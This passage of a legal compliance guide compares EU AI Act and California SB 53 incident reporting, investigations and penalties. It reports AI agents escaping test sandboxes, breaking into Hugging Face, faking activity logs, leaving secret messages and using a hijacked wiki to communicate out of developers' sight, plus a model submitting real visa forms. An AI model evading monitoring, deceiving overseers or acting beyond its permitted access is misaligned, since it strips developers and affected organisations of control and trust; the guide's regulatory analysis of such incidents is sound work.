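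On a narrow reading, a signatory has to report a breach only if it also leads to one of the outcomes in Article 3(49). The Code's category for breaches would then only shorten the deadline for some reports that would otherwise be due in 10 or 15 days. Many breaches would still qualify. An attacker who copies patients' records infringes data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and one who destroys a company's servers may do serious harm to property. It is less clear whether the theft of a model's weights would qualify if the thief does nothing with them. The developer still has its own copy, so the theft would qualify only if the loss of secrecy counts as harm to property, a term that Article 3 does not define.

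Read broadly, the Code commits signatories to reporting every serious breach, whatever its consequences. This reading would explain why the Code mentions stolen weights, since such a theft rarely injures anyone within days. It also suits the Code's purpose, because early news of stolen weights helps with assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The main objections are that the Code specifies which definition applies if two conflict, and that a voluntary code cannot add to the Act.

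The narrow reading is probably right about what Article 55 requires and therefore what the Commission could punish. A signatory should still follow the broad one, because the Commission checks whether signatories adhere to the Code and an unnecessary report has little downside. Official guidance has not settled which reading is correct. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the same definition, but for high-risk AI systems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes more generally that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

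### The deadlines

| Deadline | Trigger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours from discovery | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The police or another appropriate authority |
| 2 days from awareness | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| 5 days from awareness | A serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
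| 10 days from awareness | A death | AI Office |
| 15 days from awareness | Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | AI Office |
| 15 days from discovery | Any critical safety incident | Cal OES |
| At least every four weeks after the first report | The serious incident remains unresolved | AI Office |
| 60 days from resolution | The final report on a serious incident | AI Office |

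The Code sets the European deadlines and allows for exceptional circumstances. Article 55 requires only that companies report "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed deadline. But signatories must report a grid failure within two days, so a company that waited two months to report one would have trouble defending the delay. National authorities also receive the reports where applicable.

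In the EU, the reporting period starts on the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In the earlier hospital example, the company linked its model to the attack on 12 January 2028, so the initial report is due by 17 January. If the company files that day, updates are due by 14 February and 13 March. If it resolves the incident on 20 March, the final report is due by 19 May. Measure 9.3 does not define when an incident is resolved, so the company should record why it considers the incident resolved.

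It is safer to count the deadline from the day a company first has reasonable grounds to suspect its model was involved. The company might argue that it is not yet "aware" when it only suspects this, but that reading would undermine the duty to report on suspicion. One report can cover several similar incidents that occur close together, but the deadline for the earliest still applies.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The law does not specify whether discovery means noticing the event or realising that it qualifies. Suppose engineers notice on 1 March that a model has switched off a monitor, and conclude on 20 March that it did so by deception. The deadline could be 16 March or 4 April. The earlier date is safer, particularly because the law lets a developer amend its report when it learns more.

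SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If thieves copy a model's weights and announce that they will use the model in an attack the next day, the theft does not yet qualify, because nobody has died or been injured. SB 53 would not require the company to call the police, though any responsible company would. The rule also requires disclosure "as required by law", so it is unclear whether the rule creates a new duty or only sets a deadline for duties in other laws. A developer that alerts the police within 24 hours should still send Cal OES a separate report within 15 days.

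### Five cases under both laws

The cases below involve a frontier model that is on the EU market and whose developer has signed the Code.

| Case | AI Act and the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model's weights; no injuries | Report within 5 days, at least on the broad reading | No report |
| A user dies after following the model's wrong advice on a medicine | Report within 10 days | No report |
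| An agent acting alone permanently damages a power grid; no injuries, $300 million in damage | Report within 2 days | No report |
| A model falsifies its logs during ordinary internal work to hide that it has disabled a safety monitor; no outside harm | Probably no report, but record it as a near miss | Report within 15 days if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model gives a terrorist group expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if another attack is imminent |

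Small changes in the facts can reverse these answers. The death from bad medical advice falls outside SB 53 because the developer had not lost control of the model and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. If the model had escaped its developer's control and caused the same death, the developer would have to report it. If the agent that damaged the grid had escaped its developer's control, one broken leg in the blackout could be enough to require a report.

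The grid case also depends on the word "irreversible". If engineers restored the power within an hour, the two-day deadline might not apply, but the developer would probably still have to report the cyberattack within five days.

Under California's SB 53, whether the loss of stolen weights counts as catastrophic harm depends partly on who takes them. The law defines property to include intangible property, so losing weights worth over $1 billion might count if the model copied itself out of the company and so evaded the company's control. The same loss would not count if people stole the weights, because the definition of catastrophic harm requires the model itself to do one of the listed things.

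The falsified logs are the clearest case in which California's law requires more than the EU's. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, such as death or damage, and a model that deceives only its developer may cause no such harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a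 more capable, unreleased model.

There are no known deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion, so three of California's four incident categories do not apply. The fourth, deception, applies only if every element of its definition is met.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Evidence of this appeared in late August. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers rely on such logs to monitor their agents, so falsifying them is clearly a deceptive technique.

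The deception must also be used "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get the test answers and that evading its controls was incidental. If a court accepted that argument, the category would cover almost no incidents, because a model that subverts controls will usually do so to achieve some other goal.

SB 53's exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, so KQED overstated it in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena point out that, as far as they know, the design did not include an attack on a real company. The exclusion better fits another episode that KQED describes, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a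 closed-off computer system. Mythos did so, but then went beyond the challenge and found a way to the wider internet, so the exclusion might not cover everything it did.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, and they note that most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the potential for harm. But the agents, about 700 of them by Mission Local's account, carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists in its definition of catastrophic risk. The only part of the definition missing was the scale of the harm, and the deception category cannot require harm on that scale without duplicating the category for catastrophic harm.

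Cal OES thought OpenAI did not have to report. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke about two weeks before METR's findings became public, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. OpenAI still has a reasonable defence on increased risk, but the case is closer than Snow's answer suggests. If OpenAI learned of the falsified logs only through the investigation, a new 15-day period arguably began then. A developer that found similar evidence today would be wise to file a report.

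In the EU, the duty to report depends first on whether the Act covered the models. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that it did, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe. But DW reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 earlier that month, so some of the agents' conduct may have come before the launch. OpenAI also said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. The research exemption might apply to that model, though MLex (2026) reports that the exemption's effect is unclear once a model escapes its test. However, the Code covers indirect involvement, so the participation of one released model is probably enough.

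An attack on another company's production systems is clearly a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. If OpenAI first connected its models to the attack on 21 July, its initial report was due by 26 July. Under the Act's definition alone, the company could have argued that the attack did no serious harm to property. Whether the attack breached data protection obligations would depend on what the agents took, and in July it was still unclear whether that included data about Hugging Face's customers or partners.

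*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An attack carried out entirely by unreleased models would be the most likely to fall outside the Act. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, but California's regulator considered it too minor to require a report.

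### The German wiki and RubyGems

Less harmful incidents are harder to classify. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters established that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

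News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but he would not give the date. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets seem to rely on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one may have misunderstood which incident the report concerned.

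If OpenAI did file a report, it probably did more than the rules required. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the outcomes in Article 3(49) fits. Taking over an abandoned website may be a cybersecurity breach, but probably not a serious one. If it was serious, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its agents were responsible. A report filed only after the news broke would then have been weeks late.

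The wiki may also be relevant to California's deception category, because the agents communicated where OpenAI was not watching, which could count as subverting its monitoring. But posting on a public website is not obviously deceptive, and the connection to catastrophic risk is weaker than in the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local states that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal EU report on another incident, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. Independent researchers found evidence that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had performed harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation. If OpenAI is right, there was probably nothing to report. If the researchers are right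 but the attempt failed, it was at most a near miss, which needs no report of its own. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret the EU reporting duty fairly narrowly, though this inference is weaker if the company did report the wiki incident.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident never starts if the company fails to notice it. TNW points out that none of the monitoring in place had caught the wiki takeover. A signatory whose monitoring misses an incident might still be in breach of its separate duty to monitor.

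### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such cases and finds no attempt at concealment. If that is correct, California's deception category does not apply, however serious the breaches were. The Code's category for cyberattacks does not require deception, so whether the incidents must be reported in the EU depends on how serious each breach was and whether the models were on the market.

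A later disclosure concerned a much less serious incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

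This incident fits neither definition, because it caused no serious harm and the model apparently did not try to deceive Anthropic. Anthropic reported it to the government anyway. The incident showed that a model could treat a real website as a substitute for a broken test, and a more serious version might have done real damage. Soon afterwards, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

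### Whether California's threshold is too high

Arnold and Llerena object that California will mostly receive reports of events that everyone already knows about. A company could hardly hide a disaster that killed more than 50 people, so a mandatory report would add little. They also find the deception category circular. A developer must report such an incident only if the model deceived it and the incident demonstrates increased risk, but establishing those facts often requires the kind of information that a report is supposed to produce. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the criticism applies there too.

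In reply, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Some limit makes sense, because AI companies lose laptops and receive fraudulent emails like any other business, and Cal OES would learn nothing about dangerous models from these events. SB 53 also requires Cal OES to review every incident report from a developer, so many trivial reports would take time away from the serious ones.

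But the reply does not answer the criticism, because a developer's own models escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. That differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and a rule could cover such events without also covering lost laptops.

The statute's findings also support a lower threshold. The legislature wanted timely reports so that the government could respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in models that may threaten the public. That requires early warning, but most of the listed incidents become reportable only after someone has died or been injured. A 2025 California State Senate press release about an earlier version of the bill gave "major cyber-attacks" as an example of what developers would have to report, but the enacted list has no category specifically for cyberattacks. Senator Wiener believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered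 the Hugging Face attack, though he told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong.

The burden of reporting is a weaker argument for the present threshold. Arnold and Llerena reason that a law can cover more incidents when each report takes little work, and a California report needs only four short items. The larger burden on a company is legal risk, since a report could lead the Attorney General to investigate. That risk is a better reason to keep reports confidential, as SB 53 already does, than to require few of them. OpenAI itself now supports a stronger law.

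The European rules have the same problem to a lesser degree. The Act's definition also requires harm to have occurred, though one death or one seriously damaged property can be enough, and signatories do not have to report near misses individually. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents breached and government evaluators. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) states that companies still decide how, when and what to report. This describes California better than the EU, but the RubyGems case shows that the European threshold also leaves a good deal to the company's judgement.

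### What the reports contain and who may read them

Even if Cal OES had required a report on the Hugging Face attack, it might have learned very little from the four items SB 53 prescribes. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders needed to answer before they could judge how worrying the attack was. The table compares some of these questions with the minimum contents of each report.

| Question | EU report under the Code | Cal OES report |
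|---|---|---|
| How well did the company secure the test environment? | Any safeguard failures that contributed, by the final report | Not required |
| What instructions did the models receive? | The inputs that contributed, by the final report | Not required |
| Did the company see similar behaviour before? | Connected patterns from monitoring, by the final report | Not required |
| What did the company do to stop the attack? | Its response, in the initial report | Not required |
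| How and when did the company detect the attack? | Not listed separately | Not required |
| How quickly did it alert those affected? | Not listed separately, though it may be part of the response | Not required |

A developer can give California more information than the law requires, and one that has written a European report will already have most of it. It should still check that the two reports agree, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements could apply to either. A report that satisfies Cal OES, however, would leave most of the European form blank.

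Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires a developer to inform the public or the victim. Hugging Face had to discover the attack itself, and OpenAI published its account voluntarily. Other laws may require notice, for example when an attacker takes personal data.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the authorities that receive a report to keep it confidential. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries under suitable confidentiality agreements. If such an agreement were in place, American officials could learn about an American company's incident from the Commission or a member state.

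In California, incident reports go to Cal OES through its confidential portal and are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES can choose whether to review reports from the public. Before sharing a report with other parts of government, Cal OES or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

Fewer people may see reports of incidents from internal use. The need-to-know rule that protects the quarterly summaries refers to "any reports related to internal use", so it could also cover a report on a model that escaped from an internal test. The power to share incident reports with other officials would still apply.

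From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents that contains only anonymised and aggregated information. Anonymity may be hard to achieve because there are so few frontier developers. If the office reviewed only one incident in a year, readers could probably guess the company from almost any detail, so the office might have to publish little more than the number of incidents.

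## Preparing for investigations and penalties

An incident report, a customer's complaint or an employee's tip can lead a regulator to check whether a company does what its documents say. In the EU, the Commission can then use the formal powers it gained in August 2026. SB 53 only allows California to sue for civil penalties, and when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, it used older, broader laws.

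### From dialogue to binding orders

The AI Office's informal compliance dialogues carry no penalty of their own, but a company should answer carefully because the office can compare those answers with information it later obtains under its formal powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance | It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
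| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, itself or through independent experts | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, or have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For safeguards, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

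The European Commission can fine a company under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act for negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an information request, even if its model complies with every other rule. Suppose the Commission asks how often a company lost control of a model during testing. The safety team's register lists 41 cases, including brief escapes that harmed nobody, while the security team counts only the 12 that reached outside systems. An answer of "12" could be misleading without explaining which cases it counts. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to decide in advance who is responsible for each reply and who checks its accuracy.

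In competition cases, EU courts have held that the Commission can require a company to provide facts and documents but cannot force it to admit an infringement. The same limit is likely to apply to investigations under the AI Act.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for evaluations by the European Commission. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to change the model's state during a conversation. It can ask for at least as much access as the company's employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

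The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This protects the tests, but it removes a security control while outsiders may be working with the weights. The regulation allows this only "to the extent necessary", so a company could propose keeping its network logs while it stops recording prompts and answers.

The Commission may have trouble finding independent experts. Before appointing one, it must consider the expert's contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators, such as SecureBio, work for developers. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, and the Commission can appoint members of its own scientific panel. A company that doubts an expert's independence may submit reasoned objections.

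Before requiring measures under Article 93, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue in which the company offers commitments. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the case. This may be the best outcome for a company that can fix the problem, but the Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments.

### How a fine case proceeds

The Commission can use all these investigative powers without opening formal proceedings, so it may be closely examining a company that is not under formal investigation. It opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine.

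The European Commission can also act before that point. Its regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health. A company might challenge this power because the AI Act authorises the regulation to set only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. The Commission could answer that Article 93 of the Act already lets it restrict a model.

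Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company has no right to see the Commission's file before it receives the findings, so it has to do much of the work on its reply in that time.

The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. The rest of the file normally goes only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show the company's staff what they read. They have one week to request a version that the company may see. Because the engineers who know the model best cannot read the full file, a company at risk of a fine should find outside technical experts before the findings arrive.

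If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case, but can reopen it if the company's information was wrong or the model's systemic risks change significantly. A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### What SB 53 lets California do

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a copy of SB 53's penalty clause, lists four failures for which a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty:

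- It does not publish or transmit a required document, or the document does not comply.
- It makes a prohibited false or misleading statement.
- It does not report a critical safety incident.
- It does not comply with its own framework.

The penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek, depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for each one.

The clause leaves smaller frontier developers without a penalty, although the Attorney General might still reach them through the state's unfair competition law.

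SB 53 gives no state body the power to inspect a model, require a safeguard or stop a release. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. The Attorney General can subpoena documents, but if a company resists, the state has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a company for an incomplete reply to a request for information.

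California's procedure gives a company one clear advantage, because the state has to prove its case to a court, which then sets the penalty. In the EU, the Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine itself, and a court reviews the decision only if the company challenges it.

### Working out the penalties

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU ceiling is:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

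The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover exceeds €15 million. The table compares the ceiling with the Californian maximums. The last row uses the $2,500 that, according to Xinhua, the state is seeking for each violation of its unfair competition law.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
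| AI Act fine | $600 million | 11 days |
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| One violation of the unfair competition law | $2,500 | 4 seconds |

California would have to prove 600 violations of SB 53, each carrying the maximum penalty, to match the European ceiling. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly, so 60 violations would have been enough.

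SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a company promised in its framework to run a biological test and a cyberattack test on every model. It then released three models without either test and stated in each model's transparency report that it had followed its framework.

| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One failure to follow the framework | 1 | $1 million |
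| Each model | 3 | $3 million |
| Each missed test | 6 | $6 million |
| Each missed test and each misleading report | 9 | $9 million |
| Each day that each model was on sale, for 100 days | 300 | $300 million |

Counting each model, or each test, as a separate violation seems the most natural reading, because the company made a separate promise about each. The misleading reports should also count separately, since the clause lists them as a different failure. Counting each day as a violation is harder to defend because the statute does not mention days, and legislatures that want daily penalties usually say so. A court could also offset a high count by setting a lower penalty for each violation.

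The unfair competition law has a much smaller maximum penalty per violation, but violations can add up faster because Californian courts have sometimes counted each person misled, or each misleading message, in consumer cases. If a court counted one million users who relied on a false safety claim, the theoretical maximum against a single defendant would be $2.5 billion, more than four times the European ceiling. Courts have discretion over the amount and would probably not go that far, but SB 53's $1 million limit does not cap a company's total exposure in California.

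Article 101 of the EU AI Act does not make clear whether the 3% ceiling on fines applies to each infringement or to all the infringements in one decision. The difference could matter to a company that skipped its tests and then gave misleading answers about them. The article also mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting amounts, but it lists only fines among the Commission's powers, so the Commission would struggle to justify a daily penalty.

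The $600 million is also a maximum, and the actual fine could be lower. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take account of commitments under a code of practice, although the article does not specify how much these should reduce a signatory's fine.

### Investigations so far

The EU has moved from dialogue to formal information requests. Constantin reports that on 9 October 2026, EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their models' attacks on other organisations, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

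Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that they could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

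Much depends on whether the AI Act covers models still being tested. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would be easier to defend than treating each escape as an infringement, because the Commission would only have to show that the company had not properly assessed a risk its testing created. The Commission would still have to overcome the Act's exemption for research and testing.

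California has gone further, under different laws. In September, Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his office is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with Californian law, so other developers should expect questions too.

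The lawsuit of 16 November names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares) allow the state to seek remedies that SB 53 does not mention. Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from those practices. Suing under these laws also avoids the question of whether the attack was reportable under SB 53, which Cal OES had decided in OpenAI's favour.

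OpenAI says it is working to address misaligned activity by its models. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI argued that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". Even if true, this is a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards, though it is a better answer to the claim that its testing was unusually careless.

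Other groups are suing under the same law without waiting for the state to act. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with three other advocacy groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. It seeks court orders, not damages. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups suing over risks to the public.

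Federal regulators may also become involved. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The European Commission can also use laws other than the AI Act. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, over sexually explicit images linked to the platform's Grok tool.

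By 6 December 2026, no fine under Article 101 and no penalty under SB 53 had become public.

### Staff and expertise

The Commission has broad powers but few staff to use them. The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. That is fewer than three per provider if the AI Act covers 15 providers of such models, the upper end of the Code's estimate. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

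Before August, the office and its outside evaluators also had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access, but 36 people cannot examine every new model in depth. The office will probably concentrate on a few cases and rely on companies' own reports for the rest, so an inconsistent report is more likely to attract attention than a weak but consistent one.

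California has no comparable unit for testing models. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The first page of the state's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. They are probably enough to run a lawsuit, but judging whether a company's biological test was sound requires different skills. LawAI concludes that both the Attorney General and Cal OES need access to specialised expertise.

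This difference may influence which cases each regulator brings. California can enforce duties to produce documents and make truthful statements without testing a model, because a lawyer can prove violations from emails. Whether a company's safeguards match the state of the art is a technical question, and only the Commission has the power to access the model to investigate it.

### Employees as a source of evidence

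Regulators with few staff depend on people inside the companies. Asked about the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, told The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". An employee could have alerted the authorities earlier if the law offered enough protection.

California protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, whether to a government agency or to a manager. This includes violations of SB 53, such as a developer's failure to keep a promise in its framework. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they come from "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk, and a cautious employee may not be able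 to tell whether a danger is large enough to qualify.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. This protection has applied since 2 August 2026.

| Subject | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection, plus relatives and colleagues at risk of retaliation |
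| Infringements | Any employee may report | Anyone protected may report |
| Dangers that break no law | Covered employees only | Not covered |
| Going to the press | No express protection | Protected in limited cases, such as imminent danger or a failure by authorities to act |

The gap in the EU's column is smaller than it looks, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. An employee who reports a serious danger that the company has not addressed will therefore often also be reporting an infringement.

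In California, protection for people who report concerns about a model depends on their job and what they report. An engineer in San Francisco who learns that the company skipped a promised test can safely tell the Attorney General, because the omission violates SB 53. A salesperson in the same office who believes that the model could help terrorists, but knows of no broken rule, has no protection for reporting this because the salesperson is not a covered employee. A contractor who attacks the model for the company's red team has no protection for either kind of report, because the legislature amended the bill to remove contractors. However, LawAI suggests that someone working full-time on a long contract could argue in court for employee status. If the contractor worked in Paris, the European rules would probably apply.

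It is less certain whether the European rules help people who work in California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, so an engineer dismissed in San Francisco would struggle to rely on French law, for example, in a California court.

Anyone can still send information to the AI Office. In November 2025 the office opened a secure online channel that accepts reports in any official EU language and lets staff exchange messages with people who stay anonymous. Anonymity may be the better protection for someone outside the EU, although a detailed report can reveal who wrote it if only a few people knew the facts.

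LawAI points out that California's SB 53 does not explicitly bar large developers from trying to identify who used their anonymous internal reporting channels. A covered employee may use such a channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion and is then identified may have no claim under SB 53.

The California Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, because the employee can seek damages and a court order, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the company. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly, anonymised report on what covered employees have disclosed, which may show whether staff use these protections.

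### How a document can reach the other regulator

A company should assume that anything it gives one regulator could eventually reach the other. The simplest route is through the company, because the AI Act's confidentiality rules do not protect the copies it keeps. California could subpoena everything the company had sent to the AI Office about a particular incident.

A lawsuit can also make a company's admissions public. The California Attorney General's complaint states that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 such incidents to the public. The two counts may use different definitions, but the Commission can now use Article 91 to ask OpenAI to explain the higher one. A company that had given the Commission a lower number in answer to the same question could be fined for supplying misleading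 information, even if the incidents were minor.

Direct exchange between the regulators is more limited.

| From | To | What the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | American authorities | Confidential information under a suitable confidentiality arrangement; it is unclear whether a state, as opposed to the federal government, could be a party |
| Cal OES or the Attorney General | Legislature, Governor, federal government and state agencies | Incident reports and covered employees' reports |
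| Cal OES or the Attorney General | Commission | SB 53 does not mention it |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not outright forbid transferring a report to Brussels, but it lists the permitted recipients, which suggests that the legislature did not intend others. A report could still reach Brussels indirectly, because Cal OES could pass it to a federal agency and SB 53 sets no conditions on what that agency may do with it next.

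The European Commission's regulation on its own procedure sets tighter limits. A company that sees documents from the Commission's file may use them only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act, so it could not use a competitor's document from the file in a Californian lawsuit. People who voluntarily give the Commission documents for proceedings accept that the company under investigation may gain access to them. A whistleblower should know this before sending anything that only a few colleagues had seen.

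Companies need to take particular care with legal advice because, in American courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to one regulator may lose the right to withhold it from others. If the Commission asks why a safeguard failed, the company can supply the test results and the engineers' account without its lawyers' memo on liability. If it included the memo, California could demand it as well.

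## Running one compliance programme while the laws change

A filing under one law does not count as a filing under the other, but a company can do most of the underlying work once. It has to organise that work so that it remains usable if the law changes, because Congress may override SB 53 and California's legislature may strengthen it.

### Whether compliance with one law counts under the other

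SB 53 lets Cal OES accept federal incident-reporting rules, but no others, in place of California's. Under section 22757.13(h), which Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES may adopt regulations designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require reports to California.

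A developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to Cal OES under subdivision (i). California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones, but any failure to meet the federal rules becomes a violation of SB 53. Non-binding federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose it. The developer can later revoke its declaration.

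The route covers only the section on incidents. The duties to publish a framework and a transparency report, and to send Cal OES internal-use summaries, would continue because they are in a different section. Cal OES has also had little to designate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, found that as of June 2026 states were still legislating without a federal framework.

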